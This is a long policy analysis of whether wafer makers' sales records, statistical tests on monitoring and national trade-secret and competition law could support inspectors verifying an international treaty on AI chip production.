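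The contracts could even lead customers to buy the wrong kind of wafer. SUMCO's agreements set only a total volume, because nobody knew how much would be for leading-edge chips. When leading-edge wafers ran short, customers had to make up the total with wafers for older kinds of chips, according to Stock Alarm's transcript. In February 2026, makers of logic chips were still buying more wafers than they put into production. Hashimoto expected a sharp correction lasting until the end of the year, and said suppliers had little choice but to cooperate with it.

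The stockpiles make it hard to infer production from purchases. Suppose the declared fab reports 40,000 wafer starts a month but secretly runs 44,000. If it begins with three months' surplus stock at its declared rate, it has 120,000 spare wafers, enough to cover the hidden 4,000 a month for two and a half years without any extra orders. Inspectors would have to count the stock at the start and check it regularly, which means going inside the fab or its warehouses.

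### Renewing the contracts in a tight market

By late 2026 the market had turned again, toward shortage. Shipments of 300 mm wafers rose from about 7.8 million a month in the first quarter to about 9 million in the third, according to a chart described in Hardwareluxx's *KI-Boom erreicht den Wafermarkt* ("the AI boom reaches the wafer market"). *Sumco Aktie*, another analysis on the German investor site, reports that SUMCO said in November it was increasingly unable to deliver the 300 mm volumes customers wanted. Some customers had already begun stockpiling because they were worried about supply, according to Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

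Most of the old contracts are still running because the wafer makers extended them during the slump. In August 2025, Hashimoto expected SUMCO's to expire from around 2027. By November he expected them to expire in 2027 or 2028, with renewal talks starting in 2026 for memory makers and perhaps towards the end of 2026 for logic makers, according to must-charts. He hoped to avoid overly long terms and large volumes in the next round, but admitted that customers could be very persistent.

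For now, wafer makers are raising prices on sales outside their long-term contracts. Since October 2026, Shin-Etsu has charged more for wafers beyond the contracted volume and for customers without a long-term agreement, according to *Shin-Etsu Chemical Aktie*. In principle, this could help inspectors. If a fab bought extra wafers for undeclared production, Shin-Etsu's invoices would show some of them at the higher price. However, an honest fab with a busy quarter would have similar invoices, and a fab hiding production could ask for deliveries it had postponed earlier, so that its extra wafers would look like overdue ones.

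The shortage also makes it harder to change suppliers. Every approved maker has spare capacity in a slump, but when all of them are full, a fab that wants to leave one may find that none of the others can take it on, even though it qualified them years ago. New plants won't ease the shortage soon. Shin-Etsu's management says one would cost more than twice as much as in the last round of expansion, and SUMCO says an expansion would take several years and be unprofitable at today's prices.

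A fab's freedom to switch between approved suppliers depends heavily on the state of the market. Lock-in would be most useful to an inspectorate during a shortage and could become much less useful in the next slump.

### When a government overrides the buyer

Hashimoto said in the February 2026 call, transcribed by Stock Alarm, that Chinese chipmakers use domestic wafers regardless of yield because the government instructs them to. Six months earlier he told investors that Chinese memory makers used only Chinese-made wafers in most cases, but conceded that SUMCO could not see much of that market. He was also explaining lost sales to shareholders, so he had a motive to attribute his Chinese competitors' success to politics rather than quality.

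Even if he exaggerates, this is a worrying weakness in the lock-in claim. A fab that answers to its shareholders will be slow to leave a good foreign supplier, but a state planning to break a treaty could push its fabs onto domestic wafers years in advance and present the change as ordinary industrial policy.

### What a wafer maker's records contain

If lock-in is only partial, monitoring depends heavily on what wafer makers know about each customer. Makers need several kinds of record to run their business, and each has a weakness as evidence.

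| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | How many wafers the customer expects to need | Customers can be badly wrong |
| Long-term agreement | Total volume, price, duration and any prepayment | May not separate leading-edge wafers from others |
| Purchase orders | Product code, quantity and requested date | Customers postpone deliveries |
| Shipping records | Lot numbers, plant of origin and delivery address | The address may be a warehouse |
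| Consignment stock | Wafers the maker still owns at the customer's site, and when the customer takes them | Covers only some customers |
| Invoices | Who paid, how much and when | The payer may be a trading company |

Product codes are especially useful because they identify the kind of wafer the customer bought, and can distinguish prime wafers from test wafers and epitaxial wafers from polished ones. Lot numbers let the maker trace a delivery to the plant and crystal it came from, so an inspector who found a box of wafers at an undeclared site could ask the maker where it had sent them.

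Forecasts are the least reliable of the customer records. SUMCO's customers predicted a shortfall of 800,000 wafers a month, but there was a glut instead. The predicted shortfall would be about a tenth of the 300 mm wafers the industry shipped each month in early 2026.

Consignment records may give an inspector the closest measure of a fab's real consumption. In a consignment arrangement, the wafer maker keeps an agreed quantity of wafers at the customer's site or at a store the customer chooses. SunEdison Semiconductor charged for the wafers only when ownership passed to the customer, which typically happens when the fab takes them out of the store. The maker therefore has a running record of withdrawals, which should track wafer starts more closely than deliveries do. A fab could still withdraw wafers and hoard them, but it would have to pay for them first.

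SunEdison Semiconductor had $15.8 million of such stock at the end of 2015, down from $20.1 million a year before. At roughly $100 a wafer, $15.8 million would be about 160,000 wafers of 300 mm, though the real stock included other sizes and served several customers. All of these wafers would appear in delivery records as having reached the customer, but they would be missing from the sales figures.

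The date of a sale also depends on the maker's accounting. SUMCO records a sale when the goods arrive. According to Stock Alarm's transcript, SUMCO's sales for the last quarter of 2025 beat the forecast partly because more shipments than expected arrived before the year ended. An inspectorate that added up figures from several makers would need them all to count wafers at the same point in a sale, or it would find gaps that came only from bookkeeping.

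The customer named on an invoice may also not be the fab that uses the wafers. SUMCO made 27 percent of its 2025 revenue, or ¥110.6 billion, from Sumitomo Corporation, according to an automated company profile by Envalith (2026). Sumitomo Corporation is a Japanese trading house, which buys goods to resell them, so the customer in SUMCO's accounts for these sales is probably not the fab that used the wafers. SUMCO may still know the fab, since its engineers have to support qualification there and someone has to deliver the wafers. If SUMCO ships to Sumitomo Corporation's own warehouse, inspectors would need Sumitomo Corporation's records too.

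Wafer makers also collect information about what happens after delivery. SUMCO shows investors charts that compare the number of wafers customers buy with the number they use in production, split between logic and memory. Hashimoto admitted that the company doesn't have perfect insight into its customers' stocks, and the published charts combine many customers. But to prepare such charts and plan its own output, a maker must have some estimate of how fast its customers use wafers. Those estimates could help inspectors spot a fab whose purchases don't match its declared production, although the maker may have gotten many of the figures from the fab.

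## Would a change of wafer supplier reveal undeclared chip production?

A change of supplier is weak evidence of undeclared production, because honest fabs routinely move orders between suppliers and a cheating fab has little reason to switch. The total number of wafers a fab buys is better evidence. If all of a fab's suppliers report their sales, inspectors could notice within months that it is consistently buying far more wafers than its declared production needs, though a small excess could go unnoticed for years.

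### An invented fab and four changes

This example uses an invented fab and invented figures. The fab declares 40,000 wafer starts a month and buys 44,000 wafers from three reporting suppliers: 22,000 from A, 13,200 from B and 8,800 from C. The difference of 4,000 is normal, because engineers use some wafers to test the machines, others break or fail inspection, and a few go into stock. Each month the suppliers report their deliveries to an inspectorate, which compares the total with the declared starts.

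| Change | A | B | C | Reported total | Undeclared production? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22,000 | 13,200 | 8,800 | 44,000 | No |
| The fab moves 8,800 wafers from A to B | 13,200 | 22,000 | 8,800 | 44,000 | No |
| A non-reporting maker replaces C | 22,000 | 13,200 | 0 | 35,200 | Unclear |
| A non-reporting maker supplies a hidden line | 22,000 | 13,200 | 8,800 | 44,000 | Yes |
| The fab orders 4,400 more wafers | 24,200 | 14,520 | 9,680 | 48,400 | Unclear |

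Moving orders for 8,800 wafers from A to B makes B the main supplier and cuts A's sales to the fab by 40 percent. But the total stays the same, so the fab has no extra wafers to make chips on. An inspectorate that received only A's figures might conclude that the fab had found a secret source. If it also had B's figures, it would see that B had supplied the 8,800 wafers.

When a non-reporting maker replaces C, the reported total drops to 35,200 wafers a month, 4,800 fewer than the fab says it starts. The fab must be using up stock or buying from someone who does not report, and inspectors would know to ask as soon as the first month's figures came in. The fab may have an innocent explanation, such as a cheaper domestic maker, and invoices for 8,800 wafers a month to support it. But from then on, inspectors would be relying on the fab's own paperwork for a fifth of its supply. If the new maker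 actually delivered 13,200 wafers a month, A's and B's records would not reveal the other 4,400.

To avoid drawing attention, a state that wanted to cheat would leave its orders with A, B and C unchanged and have the non-reporting maker supply the hidden line separately. The records of the three reporting suppliers would then look the same as before, so a switch that sets off an alarm would mostly come from an honest fab.

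If the fab orders 4,400 more wafers from A, B and C, the inspectorate at least has some direct evidence, because the wafers for any undeclared chips would be in the suppliers' figures. But the fab might only be building up stock, as some of SUMCO's customers did in 2026. One month's figures can't distinguish stockpiling from undeclared production, so the inspectorate has to wait to see whether the excess continues.

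A fab could also make undeclared chips without buying extra wafers, by using some of its test wafers. SunEdison Semiconductor described its test wafers as substantially the same as its polished ones in cleanliness, and in some cases in flatness, though their other specifications were generally looser. A state willing to accept a poor yield could make chips on some of them. Suppose the invented fab really needs only 3,000 of its 4,000 spare wafers each month. It could use the other 1,000 for undeclared chips without changing its orders, so its suppliers would notice nothing new. Inspectors would have to check how the fab uses its spare wafers when the agreement begins, rather than accept 4,000 a month as normal.

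### How long an excess takes to show

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses a standard measure called "material unaccounted for" to handle a similar problem. It is the stock at the start of a period, plus what arrived, minus what left, minus the stock at the end. For a fab, "what left" would mean the wafers it started, tested or scrapped. The result should be zero, and if it is well above zero, some wafers went somewhere the fab has not declared.

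Inspectors outside the fab would know only the deliveries and the declared starts. They would have to assume that the usual gap of 4,000 wafers between the two went to tests, scrap and stock, and treat any departure from that figure as noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2,200 wafers a month, or 5 percent of purchases, so that the gap falls within 2,200 of its usual size in about two months out of three. This assumption is modest, because a single fab's monthly purchases probably vary more than wafer shipments for the whole industry, which fell 4.7 percent between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, a drop SEMI (2026) considered typical for the season.

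The simplest test is to add up the monthly differences. If the excess is d wafers a month, it grows to n × d after n months. Noise that is independent from month to month partly cancels out, so its standard deviation grows only to 2,200 × √n. The inspectors also need to choose how large the total must be before they raise an alarm. Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015), in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, describe nuclear systems that raise one at two to three standard deviations. With a threshold of three, the expected excess reaches the alarm level after

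n = (3 × 2,200 ÷ d)² months.

An excess of 4,400 wafers a month would take 2.25 months to reach the alarm threshold, so it would cross in the third month. An excess of 1,000 would take 43.6 months and cross in the 44th. A test in the month of crossing has only about an even chance of raising the alarm, because noise may push the total above or below the threshold. For a 90 percent chance, the inspectors would have to wait 5 months for the larger excess and 89 for the smaller.

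Whether 44 months is too slow depends on what the state can make in that time. On the earlier assumptions (dies of 800 square millimetres, 65 to a wafer, half of them working), 1,000 wafers a month produce 32,500 working dies, each of which could be the core of an AI accelerator. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10-megawatt data centre holds roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, and they consider satellites reliable only for finding data centres above that size. One month's dies could therefore fill three data centres at that limit. After 44 months the state would have 1.43 million dies, equal to about 7 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide.

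These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The state would also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, both hard to get in secret. Some accelerators combine two large dies, which would halve the number of accelerators, and a fab using older machines might get a much lower yield.

| Extra wafers a month | Time to reach the alarm level, independent noise | Working dies by then | Time to reach the alarm level, correlated noise |
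|---|---|---|---|
| 4,400 | 3 months | 429,000 | 15 months |
| 2,000 | 11 months | 715,000 | 94 months |
| 1,000 | 44 months | 1,430,000 | 388 months |

Worryingly, the middle columns show that a patient state gets more chips. If it halves the monthly excess, detection takes about four times as long, so it gets about twice as many dies before the alarm. Burr and colleagues found the same pattern in nuclear accounting, where the usual tests, run at fixed intervals, are less likely to detect a loss that the diverter spreads over several periods. A running total helps because it responds to the number of missing wafers however the state spreads them out, but it can't overcome noise larger than the excess.

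The parties to an AI treaty would have to decide how much undeclared production they could tolerate, and for how long. The IAEA's advisers faced a similar decision. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, they defined four goals: the quantity that matters, the time allowed to detect it, the probability of detecting it and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 they recommended values for these as provisional guidelines, not requirements. If the quantity that mattered for AI were 10,000 accelerators, making them would take only about 310 wafers. That is a seventh of one month's assumed noise, so purchase records could not reliably reveal their production at a fab of this size.

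The larger excess, 4,400 extra wafers a month, is more promising. A wafer spends about three months in an advanced fab, so inspectors who noticed the excess in the third month could act about when the first undeclared chips were finished.

### Why inventory cycles make detection slower

A fab that is building up stock tends to order more wafers than it uses for months in a row, and then fewer for months while it draws the stock down. The calculation above assumes instead that a high month is as likely to be followed by a low month as by another high one. In a run of high months, the errors add up instead of cancelling, and for a long time the total looks just like the one that undeclared production would cause.

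The right-hand column of the table uses the same monthly noise of 2,200 wafers but an assumed correlation of 0.8 between one month and the next, so a typical deviation takes about three months to halve. An excess of 4,400 wafers a month then takes 15 months to reach the alarm level, and an excess of 1,000 takes more than 32 years. Actual inventory cycles can last longer than this assumption implies. For example, Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q4 2025 earnings summary* reports that SUMCO expected the inventory correction for older kinds of chips to last through 2026.

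The 32-year figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because a fab can't keep adding to its wafer stock forever. If the hypothetical fab has room for at most 120,000 extra wafers, or three months of declared starts, stockpiling could no longer explain an excess of 1,000 wafers a month after ten years, or an excess of 4,400 a month after a little over two years. Detection would still come far too late to stop a state from building a large stock of accelerators.

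Some other errors do cancel out. If inspectors overcount a warehouse at the end of March, the March balance looks too low and the April balance too high. Mismatches in timing have a similar effect. In a simulated nuclear plant, Burr and colleagues found apparent imbalances of roughly −1 to +2 percent in one tank, only because changes in flow did not coincide exactly with the recordings. For the invented fab, 2 percent is 880 wafers. A lorry that left the supplier on the last day of the month could explain a gap of that size, and its wafers would appear in the next month's figures.

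Inspectors could correct for inventory cycles much better if they were allowed to count the stock. Detection time grows with the square of the noise, so even a modest reduction in noise shortens it considerably. If counting the stock and checking the scrap reduced the noise from 2,200 wafers a month to 500, and the remaining noise was independent from month to month, an excess of 1,000 wafers a month would reach the alarm level in three months instead of 44.

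Wafers are easier to monitor in this respect than much nuclear material. The IAEA distinguishes material in item form, such as fuel assemblies that inspectors can identify and count one by one, from bulk material, such as powders and liquids, which they have to measure. When a plant handles a large flow of bulk material, even a small percentage error can amount to a lot of material. In 1990, Marvin Miller of MIT concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at plutonium plants with large throughput, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. He blamed political obstacles as well as technical ones.

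Inspectors could count blank wafers in a storeroom almost exactly, because the wafers are separate items and each 300 mm wafer has its own code. Counting gets harder once the wafers enter production. The IAEA's methods for plants that handle only items depend on the items staying unaltered on site, but a fab alters its wafers at every step and finally cuts them up. Still, most of the uncertainty about a fab comes from limits on what inspectors may look at, which an agreement could loosen.

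Without access to the storeroom, the inspectorate could compare fabs of the same kind. If the reports show memory fabs generally buying 8 percent more wafers than usual, a memory fab that buys 8 percent more is probably following the market, but the inspectorate should question one that buys 18 percent more. For 2025 and 2026, SEMI expected strong demand for wafers for advanced AI chips but only gradual stabilisation for older chips. An inspectorate that compared a leading-edge logic fab with the industry average would therefore find an excess that came only from the AI boom.

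### How many alarms would be real?

If an inspectorate treated every large switch between suppliers as a possible violation, nearly all of its alarms would be false. Suppose it monitors 50 fabs with four suppliers each, which makes 200 pairs of fab and supplier. If each pair has a 5 percent chance per year of an innocent switch large enough to set off an alarm, there will be about 10 false alarms a year. If there is also one real violation a decade, and it causes a suspicious switch half the time, there will be one true alarm every 20 years on average. Inspectors would investigate about 200 false alarms in that time.

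The ratio depends on assumptions that are all guesses. If there were one violation a year instead of one a decade, about 1 alarm in 21 would be real. But the 5 percent rate for innocent switches may be too low, since TSMC uses regular performance reviews of its suppliers when it decides what to buy. Innocent switches would also come in waves, because a shortage, a price rise or an earthquake affects many fabs at once. During a wave, the inspectorate would have the most alarms to investigate and would be most likely to miss a real one.

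Tests on the total number of wafers also cause false alarms, but inspectors can control how many by choosing the alarm threshold. Testing 50 fabs every month means 600 tests a year. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, a threshold of two standard deviations above expected purchases would give about 14 false alarms a year, and a threshold of three would give fewer than one. If the noise is correlated, inspectors would need to calculate a new threshold, because a single stock-building cycle could otherwise set off alarms at many fabs.

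Designers of nuclear safeguards accept some false alarms because they expect a second check. *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023) examines whether a detector outside a plant could tell that one of its six reactors had stopped running. The targets are a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 10 percent chance of missing a real change. The study warns against relying on the signal alone to detect diversion and allows time for further inspections.

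A second check would help with wafers too. When a switch sets off an alarm, the inspectorate could ask the old and new suppliers for their monthly deliveries and the date when the fab approved the new wafers. If this check cleared 95 percent of the innocent switches and wrongly cleared 10 percent of the real violations, about 0.5 false alarms and 0.045 true ones would remain each year, so 1 in 12 would be real. That would justify inspecting a fab roughly once every two years. Fabs could reduce the number of alarms further by announcing planned switches in advance, although a dishonest fab could do the same.

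All of this requires the new supplier to answer the inspectors' questions. If it doesn't, they can't confirm how many wafers it delivers, and questioning the old supplier won't resolve the alarm.

### What slow qualification adds

Watching qualification could give earlier warning than watching monthly wafer totals. A careful fab starts qualifying a new leading-edge wafer perhaps six months to a year before ordering it in volume, but monthly totals change only when the extra wafers start to arrive.

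But only the fab and the new wafer maker would know about the tests. Suppose the invented fab plans to replace C with another maker, D. If D reports only its regular sales, the inspectorate learns nothing until the large orders begin. If D doesn't report at all, the inspectorate never learns of the tests, and C's sales don't fall until the tests are over. Slow qualification gives a useful warning only if D reports samples and qualification work as well as sales.

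If D did report all of that, its sales would soon appear in the fab's total anyway. Slow qualification could then usefully give the inspectorate more time, but it would not reveal any production that D's later sales figures would miss. The information is most useful when a fab qualifies a wafer that its declared plans don't require. For instance, a fab that says it makes only simple controller chips would have trouble explaining why it was testing the epitaxial wafers used for leading-edge logic.

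A secret fab has no existing supplier to change, so inspectors would have to look for new customers instead. Few 300 mm fabs exist, and wafer makers generally know who runs them, so their sales staff would notice an unfamiliar buyer asking for samples of leading-edge wafers. That is a fair argument for requiring suppliers to report new customers quickly, but such reports would not reveal a secret fab if the state ordered its wafers through a declared one.

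If the declared fab in the hypothetical example bought 4,400 extra wafers a month and sent them to a secret fab, the inspectorate would again have to find the excess in a noisy total. The secret fab could use the same type of wafer as the declared fab and test the wafers without telling the supplier.

The history of nuclear inspections gives some reason for caution about detecting secret fabs. Baker found that the older IAEA system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. However, the weapons programmes involved were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. States strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. The IAEA now gets much of its help in finding secret sites from tips by national intelligence agencies. Wafer suppliers' records could support this work, for instance by showing that a company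 linked to a suspect building had asked for samples.

Baker's assessment of AI chip monitoring is consistent with a supporting role for supplier records. The measures that Baker expects to detect at least 90 percent of attempted violations include instruments on chip-making machines and a combination of checks for undeclared machines. Purchase records appear only as part of that combination, and Baker's measures at that level do not include monitoring suppliers' sales to find secret fabs.

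The slow pace of supplier qualification therefore seems modestly useful for monitoring, because it can help inspectors raise questions earlier about fabs they already know. It gives them little reason to expect that tracking wafers will lead them to secret fabs.

### Gaps in coverage, and what could close them

The most serious gap is wafer makers that don't report. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends tracing chip-making inputs that come from few sources and are hard to replicate. Wafers fit that description less well now that China has its own makers. If China stayed outside the agreement, those makers could supply undeclared chip production without being detected.

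If China joined, the agreement could require declared fabs to buy wafers only from reporting suppliers. This would make inspections much simpler, because any box of wafers from an unlisted maker would be a violation, whatever the fab meant to do with it. Inspectors could check the supplier codes on stored wafers instead of inferring the fab's purpose from monthly totals.

The rule would not help at a site that inspectors don't know about. States would have to rely on other methods to find it. Barnett and colleagues list several, including surveillance to detect the construction of new fabs. An electricity supply much larger than a building's declared purpose requires would also be suspicious, regardless of where the wafers came from.

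Reports that cover only finished wafers could also miss silicon sold in earlier forms. SunEdison Semiconductor sometimes sold ingots (the uncut crystals) and scrap wafers to makers of chips and equipment. A state with its own saws and polishing machines could turn imported ingots into wafers that no reporting supplier had sold. The treaty could address this by making suppliers report ingots too. Few fabs need ingots, so an unexpected buyer would probably stand out more than an unexpected buyer of finished wafers.

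Stockpiles create a different problem, because the state can buy the wafers before anyone has to report them. A stock of 120,000 wafers could supply the hypothetical fab's hidden production for years. At 25 wafers to a box, it would fill 4,800 boxes, which would fit in an inconspicuous warehouse. Old wafers might need cleaning before use, but a government could manage that easily. Large stocks are also easy to explain, since Semicon Alpha described chipmakers' wafer inventories as mostly still at record levels well after the slump in demand.

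An agreement could require an initial count of declared wafer stocks and limit their size. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets its executive council cap annual production of AI chips so that no state builds up enough capacity to break out of the agreement quickly, and a cap on stored wafers would serve the same purpose. Inspectors could not count wafers in a secret warehouse, but they could ask wafer makers for several years of delivery records and compare these with each fab's past output. The records would cover many millions of wafers, so even a careful comparison could miss a stockpile of 120,000. A state could hide fewer wafers this way if reporting began earlier.

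A fab that buys wafers through a reseller may not appear in the wafer maker's customer records. SUMCO already sells a large share of its wafers through a trading house, which is not suspicious in itself. Front companies have apparently evaded stricter controls than any that apply to wafers. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC despite US export controls. Wafers would be easier to move. A thousand of them fit in 40 boxes, contain about 130 kilograms of silicon and cost roughly $100,000, so neither the shipment nor the payment would look unusual.

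The treaty could also require resellers to report, and wafer makers to record which fab will use each delivery. The inspectorate could then check that every wafer a reseller buys either reaches a declared fab or is still in the reseller's warehouse. A reseller that lied about its deliveries would also need a fab willing to confirm them. This would make fraud harder, though a state that controlled both companies could arrange it.

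Even if a supplier reports the correct delivery address, the wafers may be used elsewhere. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, from the newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes two fabs of the Chinese foundry SMIC that share an automated overhead track for wafers. They work as one fab, but US export rules treat them as two, and only one is on the US restricted list. Under a treaty, a supplier could truthfully report deliveries to the declared building while the wafers ended up in the other. Inspectors could avoid this by keeping one account for both buildings, just as the IAEA draws its accounting areas around the material it wants to follow. They would first have to find the track, by visiting the site or getting good pictures of it.

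Slow preparation may be the hardest problem to solve. A government that expected an agreement in five years could gradually raise a fab's wafer purchases, approve domestic suppliers and build the hidden line before reporting began. If the invented fab were already buying 48,400 wafers a month on the first day, the inspectorate would treat a gap of 8,400 wafers as normal. A statistical test for change would then find no excess, because purchases would not rise after reporting began.

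Comparing similar fabs would help, since the operator of a fab that needs twice as many spare wafers as the others would have to explain why. A thorough inspection at the start would help more. Insiders might help most, because preparation on this scale involves purchasing staff, process engineers and probably the wafer maker's own technicians. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective across many kinds of violation. Preparing slowly would make a state's purchases look more normal, but the state would have to keep more people quiet for longer.

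## May wafer makers in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea lawfully disclose what each customer buys?

A wafer maker in any of these countries would take a real legal risk if it volunteered its customers' order volumes to an international inspectorate. Most of that risk would disappear if its own government ordered it to report them. All four governments could pass a law requiring such reports. Their current powers to question companies mostly concern supply shortages, statistics or export controls, and give officials no clear right to send the answers to an international body.

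Contracts, trade secret law and competition law limit what wafer makers may disclose. A contract protects whatever the customer and supplier agreed to keep private. Trade secret law protects valuable information from misuse, and competition law stops rivals from learning so much about each other's business that they no longer need to compete.

### What the supply contract forbids

Fabs and wafer makers usually sign a confidentiality agreement before they exchange specifications. These agreements are private, but confidentiality terms follow a common pattern across industries. Each side may use what it learns only for the deal and may show it only to staff and advisers who need it. Forecasts, orders and deliveries normally count as confidential. SUMCO would therefore probably break its contract if it told an inspector how many wafers TSMC had bought, even if the inspector promised to keep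 the number secret.

Most of these clauses make an exception for disclosures that the law requires. The supplier usually has to warn the customer first, if it legally can, and reveal no more than it must. A court order or a binding demand under a statute meets the exception, but a ministry's voluntary questionnaire does not. A letter from an international body probably doesn't either, because the body has no power over a company until a national law grants it.

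In 2015, US rules generally required a listed company to name any customer behind 10 percent or more of its sales if losing that customer would seriously hurt the business, which is presumably why SunEdison Semiconductor named TSMC as a customer. Taiwan's rules also require listed companies to name their largest suppliers in their annual reports, but a company may use a code if a contract forbids it to reveal the name. This is probably why TSMC's annual report lists "A Company" and "B Company" among its suppliers. A reporting law with the same exception would be useless to inspectors, because any fab could keep its name out of the reports by adding a confidentiality clause to its wafer contracts.

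A customer can also agree to the disclosure. A state that joined the treaty could require its fabs to sign waivers covering all their wafer suppliers, at home and abroad. This would remove the contract problem for those fabs, and most of the trade secret problem, without changing the law in the supplier's country. Waivers would not help with a secret fab that buys through a front company, because the front company would never sign. Catching that buyer would require a law that makes suppliers report all their customers, including those that object.

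### Customer volumes as trade secrets

All four countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect information that has commercial value because it is secret, if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The national definitions follow this minimum standard closely. *Trade Secrets* (Goto and Murakami, 2020) quotes a translation of Japan's definition, which covers "any other technical or operational information useful for business activities". Germany also requires a legitimate interest in secrecy, and South Korea requires independent economic value. The preamble to the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, on which Germany's law is based, gives information on customers and suppliers as an example.

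A fab's wafer purchases easily meet these tests. Rivals could use purchase data to estimate the fab's output, see when it was expanding and judge how badly it needed supplies. The names of large customers are not always secret, since Siltronic publishes its top three, but the volumes, products and delivery addresses are.

It is less clear whose secret the purchase records are. The wafer maker compiled them and could normally publish its own sales. But the records also reveal the customer's production plans, which the customer shared in confidence, so a careful lawyer would advise the maker to treat them as the customer's secret too.

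The four countries' trade secret laws differ on what happens if a maker discloses a customer's purchases without permission. In Japan and South Korea, a company that received a secret lawfully breaks trade secret law by disclosing it only if it aims to gain an improper benefit or harm the holder. A maker trying to help enforce a treaty could argue that it had neither aim. Its customer could still sue for breach of contract. Goto, Murakami and Ishii (2025), in *Japan Law and Practice*, note that contract and tort law may also protect secrets in Japan.

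Taiwan and Germany are stricter. Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act counts breach of a duty of secrecy as an improper means of disclosure, and section 4 of Germany's Trade Secrets Act (GeschGehG) forbids disclosure in breach of such a duty. In both countries the customer could bring a civil claim under the trade secret law itself, whatever the maker's motive. Criminal liability requires a further intent, but in Germany an intent to benefit a third party can be enough. Whether an inspectorate counts as such a third party could be disputed in court, and a cautious executive would want to avoid that risk.

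A domestic legal duty to disclose makes disclosure lawful in all four countries. Public-law rules on disclosure override the German act, which also permits any disclosure that another law allows. The EU directive likewise leaves in place national rules that require companies to give trade secrets to public authorities. The criminal codes of Japan, Taiwan and South Korea excuse acts that the law requires. This protection comes from each country's own law, so a Japanese maker that obeyed a foreign government's order could not assume that a Japanese court would excuse it.

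### Competition law, and what rivals may learn

Competition law is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, because an inspectorate doesn't compete with wafer makers. If each maker reports separately to its own government, its rivals learn nothing. The risk is that makers learn each other's sales, either by preparing their reports together or by working the figures out from totals the inspectorate publishes.

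That second problem is hard to avoid in an industry with five large suppliers. Suppose a fab buys 30,000 wafers a month from two makers, and the inspectorate publishes the total. The maker that sold 18,000 would know that its rival had sold 12,000. It could then estimate how much business it might win or lose by changing its price.

US officials had a rough guide to safe sharing, called a "safety zone", until they withdrew it in 2023. It was first written for healthcare but widely used elsewhere. It covered data more than three months old that a third party had combined from at least five companies, none of which could account for more than 25 percent of the total. Even a worldwide total for wafers would not have qualified, because Shin-Etsu alone has about a third of the market.

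South Korea has the most explicit rule of the four. Since the end of 2021, its competition act has covered agreements between rivals to exchange information such as prices, output, shipments, stocks and sales volumes, where the exchange substantially restricts competition. Inspectors would want much the same information. Taiwan's Fair Trade Act forbids concerted action by competitors that could affect the market. In Germany, both national and EU law apply, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. For Siltronic, the maximum fine would have been about €135 million, based on its 2025 sales.

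Japan's Antimonopoly Act forbids rivals from fixing prices or output. It also forbids unfair practices such as joint refusals to deal, according to the Japan Fair Trade Commission (2025) in *経済安全保障に関連した事業者の取組における独占禁止法上の基本的な考え方* ("basic view under the Antimonopoly Act of companies' economic security efforts"). If several wafer makers shared information about a suspicious customer and jointly stopped supplying it, they could break this law even if their suspicions were right. Each maker would be much safer reporting the customer and leaving any embargo to the government.

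PwC (2026), in *経済安全保障と独占禁止法に関する事例集の公表* ("publication of the casebook on economic security and the Antimonopoly Act"), describes Japanese firms as reluctant to cooperate because of vague worries about breaking the Act. The Commission and two ministries responded with 15 hypothetical cases, which METI announced in English in *Casebook on Economic Security and the Antimonopoly Act Released* (2025). One case involves companies that exchange information about critical raw materials and buy them jointly, and another involves allocating scarce products among customers.

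The casebook, *経済安全保障と独占禁止法に関する事例集* (2025), does not give blanket permission. The Commission judged only the facts put to it, and warned that real cases need their own assessment and that foreign competition laws may also apply. PwC found no new legal reasoning in it. A wafer maker could use the casebook to plan a cautious exchange of data, but would still want a statute authorizing disclosure before sharing anything about its customers.

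A statute can protect companies here too, if it leaves them no choice. The EU's highest court held in Ladbroke Racing (1997) that the ban on anti-competitive agreements does not apply to conduct that national law requires. Companies remain liable if the law only encourages the conduct. A treaty law should therefore specify what each maker must report and to whom, so that the makers don't have to agree on this among themselves.

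### Japan

Japan matters most, because Shin-Etsu and SUMCO together make roughly half of the world's wafers. Japan's trade secret rules are in the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. The Japan Patent Attorneys Association's *Overview of the Unfair Competition Prevention Act* (2025) lists seven kinds of violation involving trade secrets and six involving "shared data with limited access". The Government of Japan's *Unfair Competition Prevention Act*, an English text that includes the 2023 revisions, contains both groups. Shared data with limited access means a large collection of electronic data that a business regularly supplies to chosen recipients, so a shared database of wafer sales might have some legal protection even for entries that were no longer strictly secret.

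The closest existing power Japan's government has to collect the data is in the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, which aims to protect supplies of critical goods. Semiconductors have been listed as critical since December 2022, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act?*. Article 48(1) lets a minister ask companies that make, import or sell a product in the minister's field for reports on the production, sale, procurement and storage of that product and its raw materials (Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Promotion of Ensuring National Security through Integrated Implementation* (2022)). This would cover the wafer makers and SUMCO's main reseller, Sumitomo Corporation.

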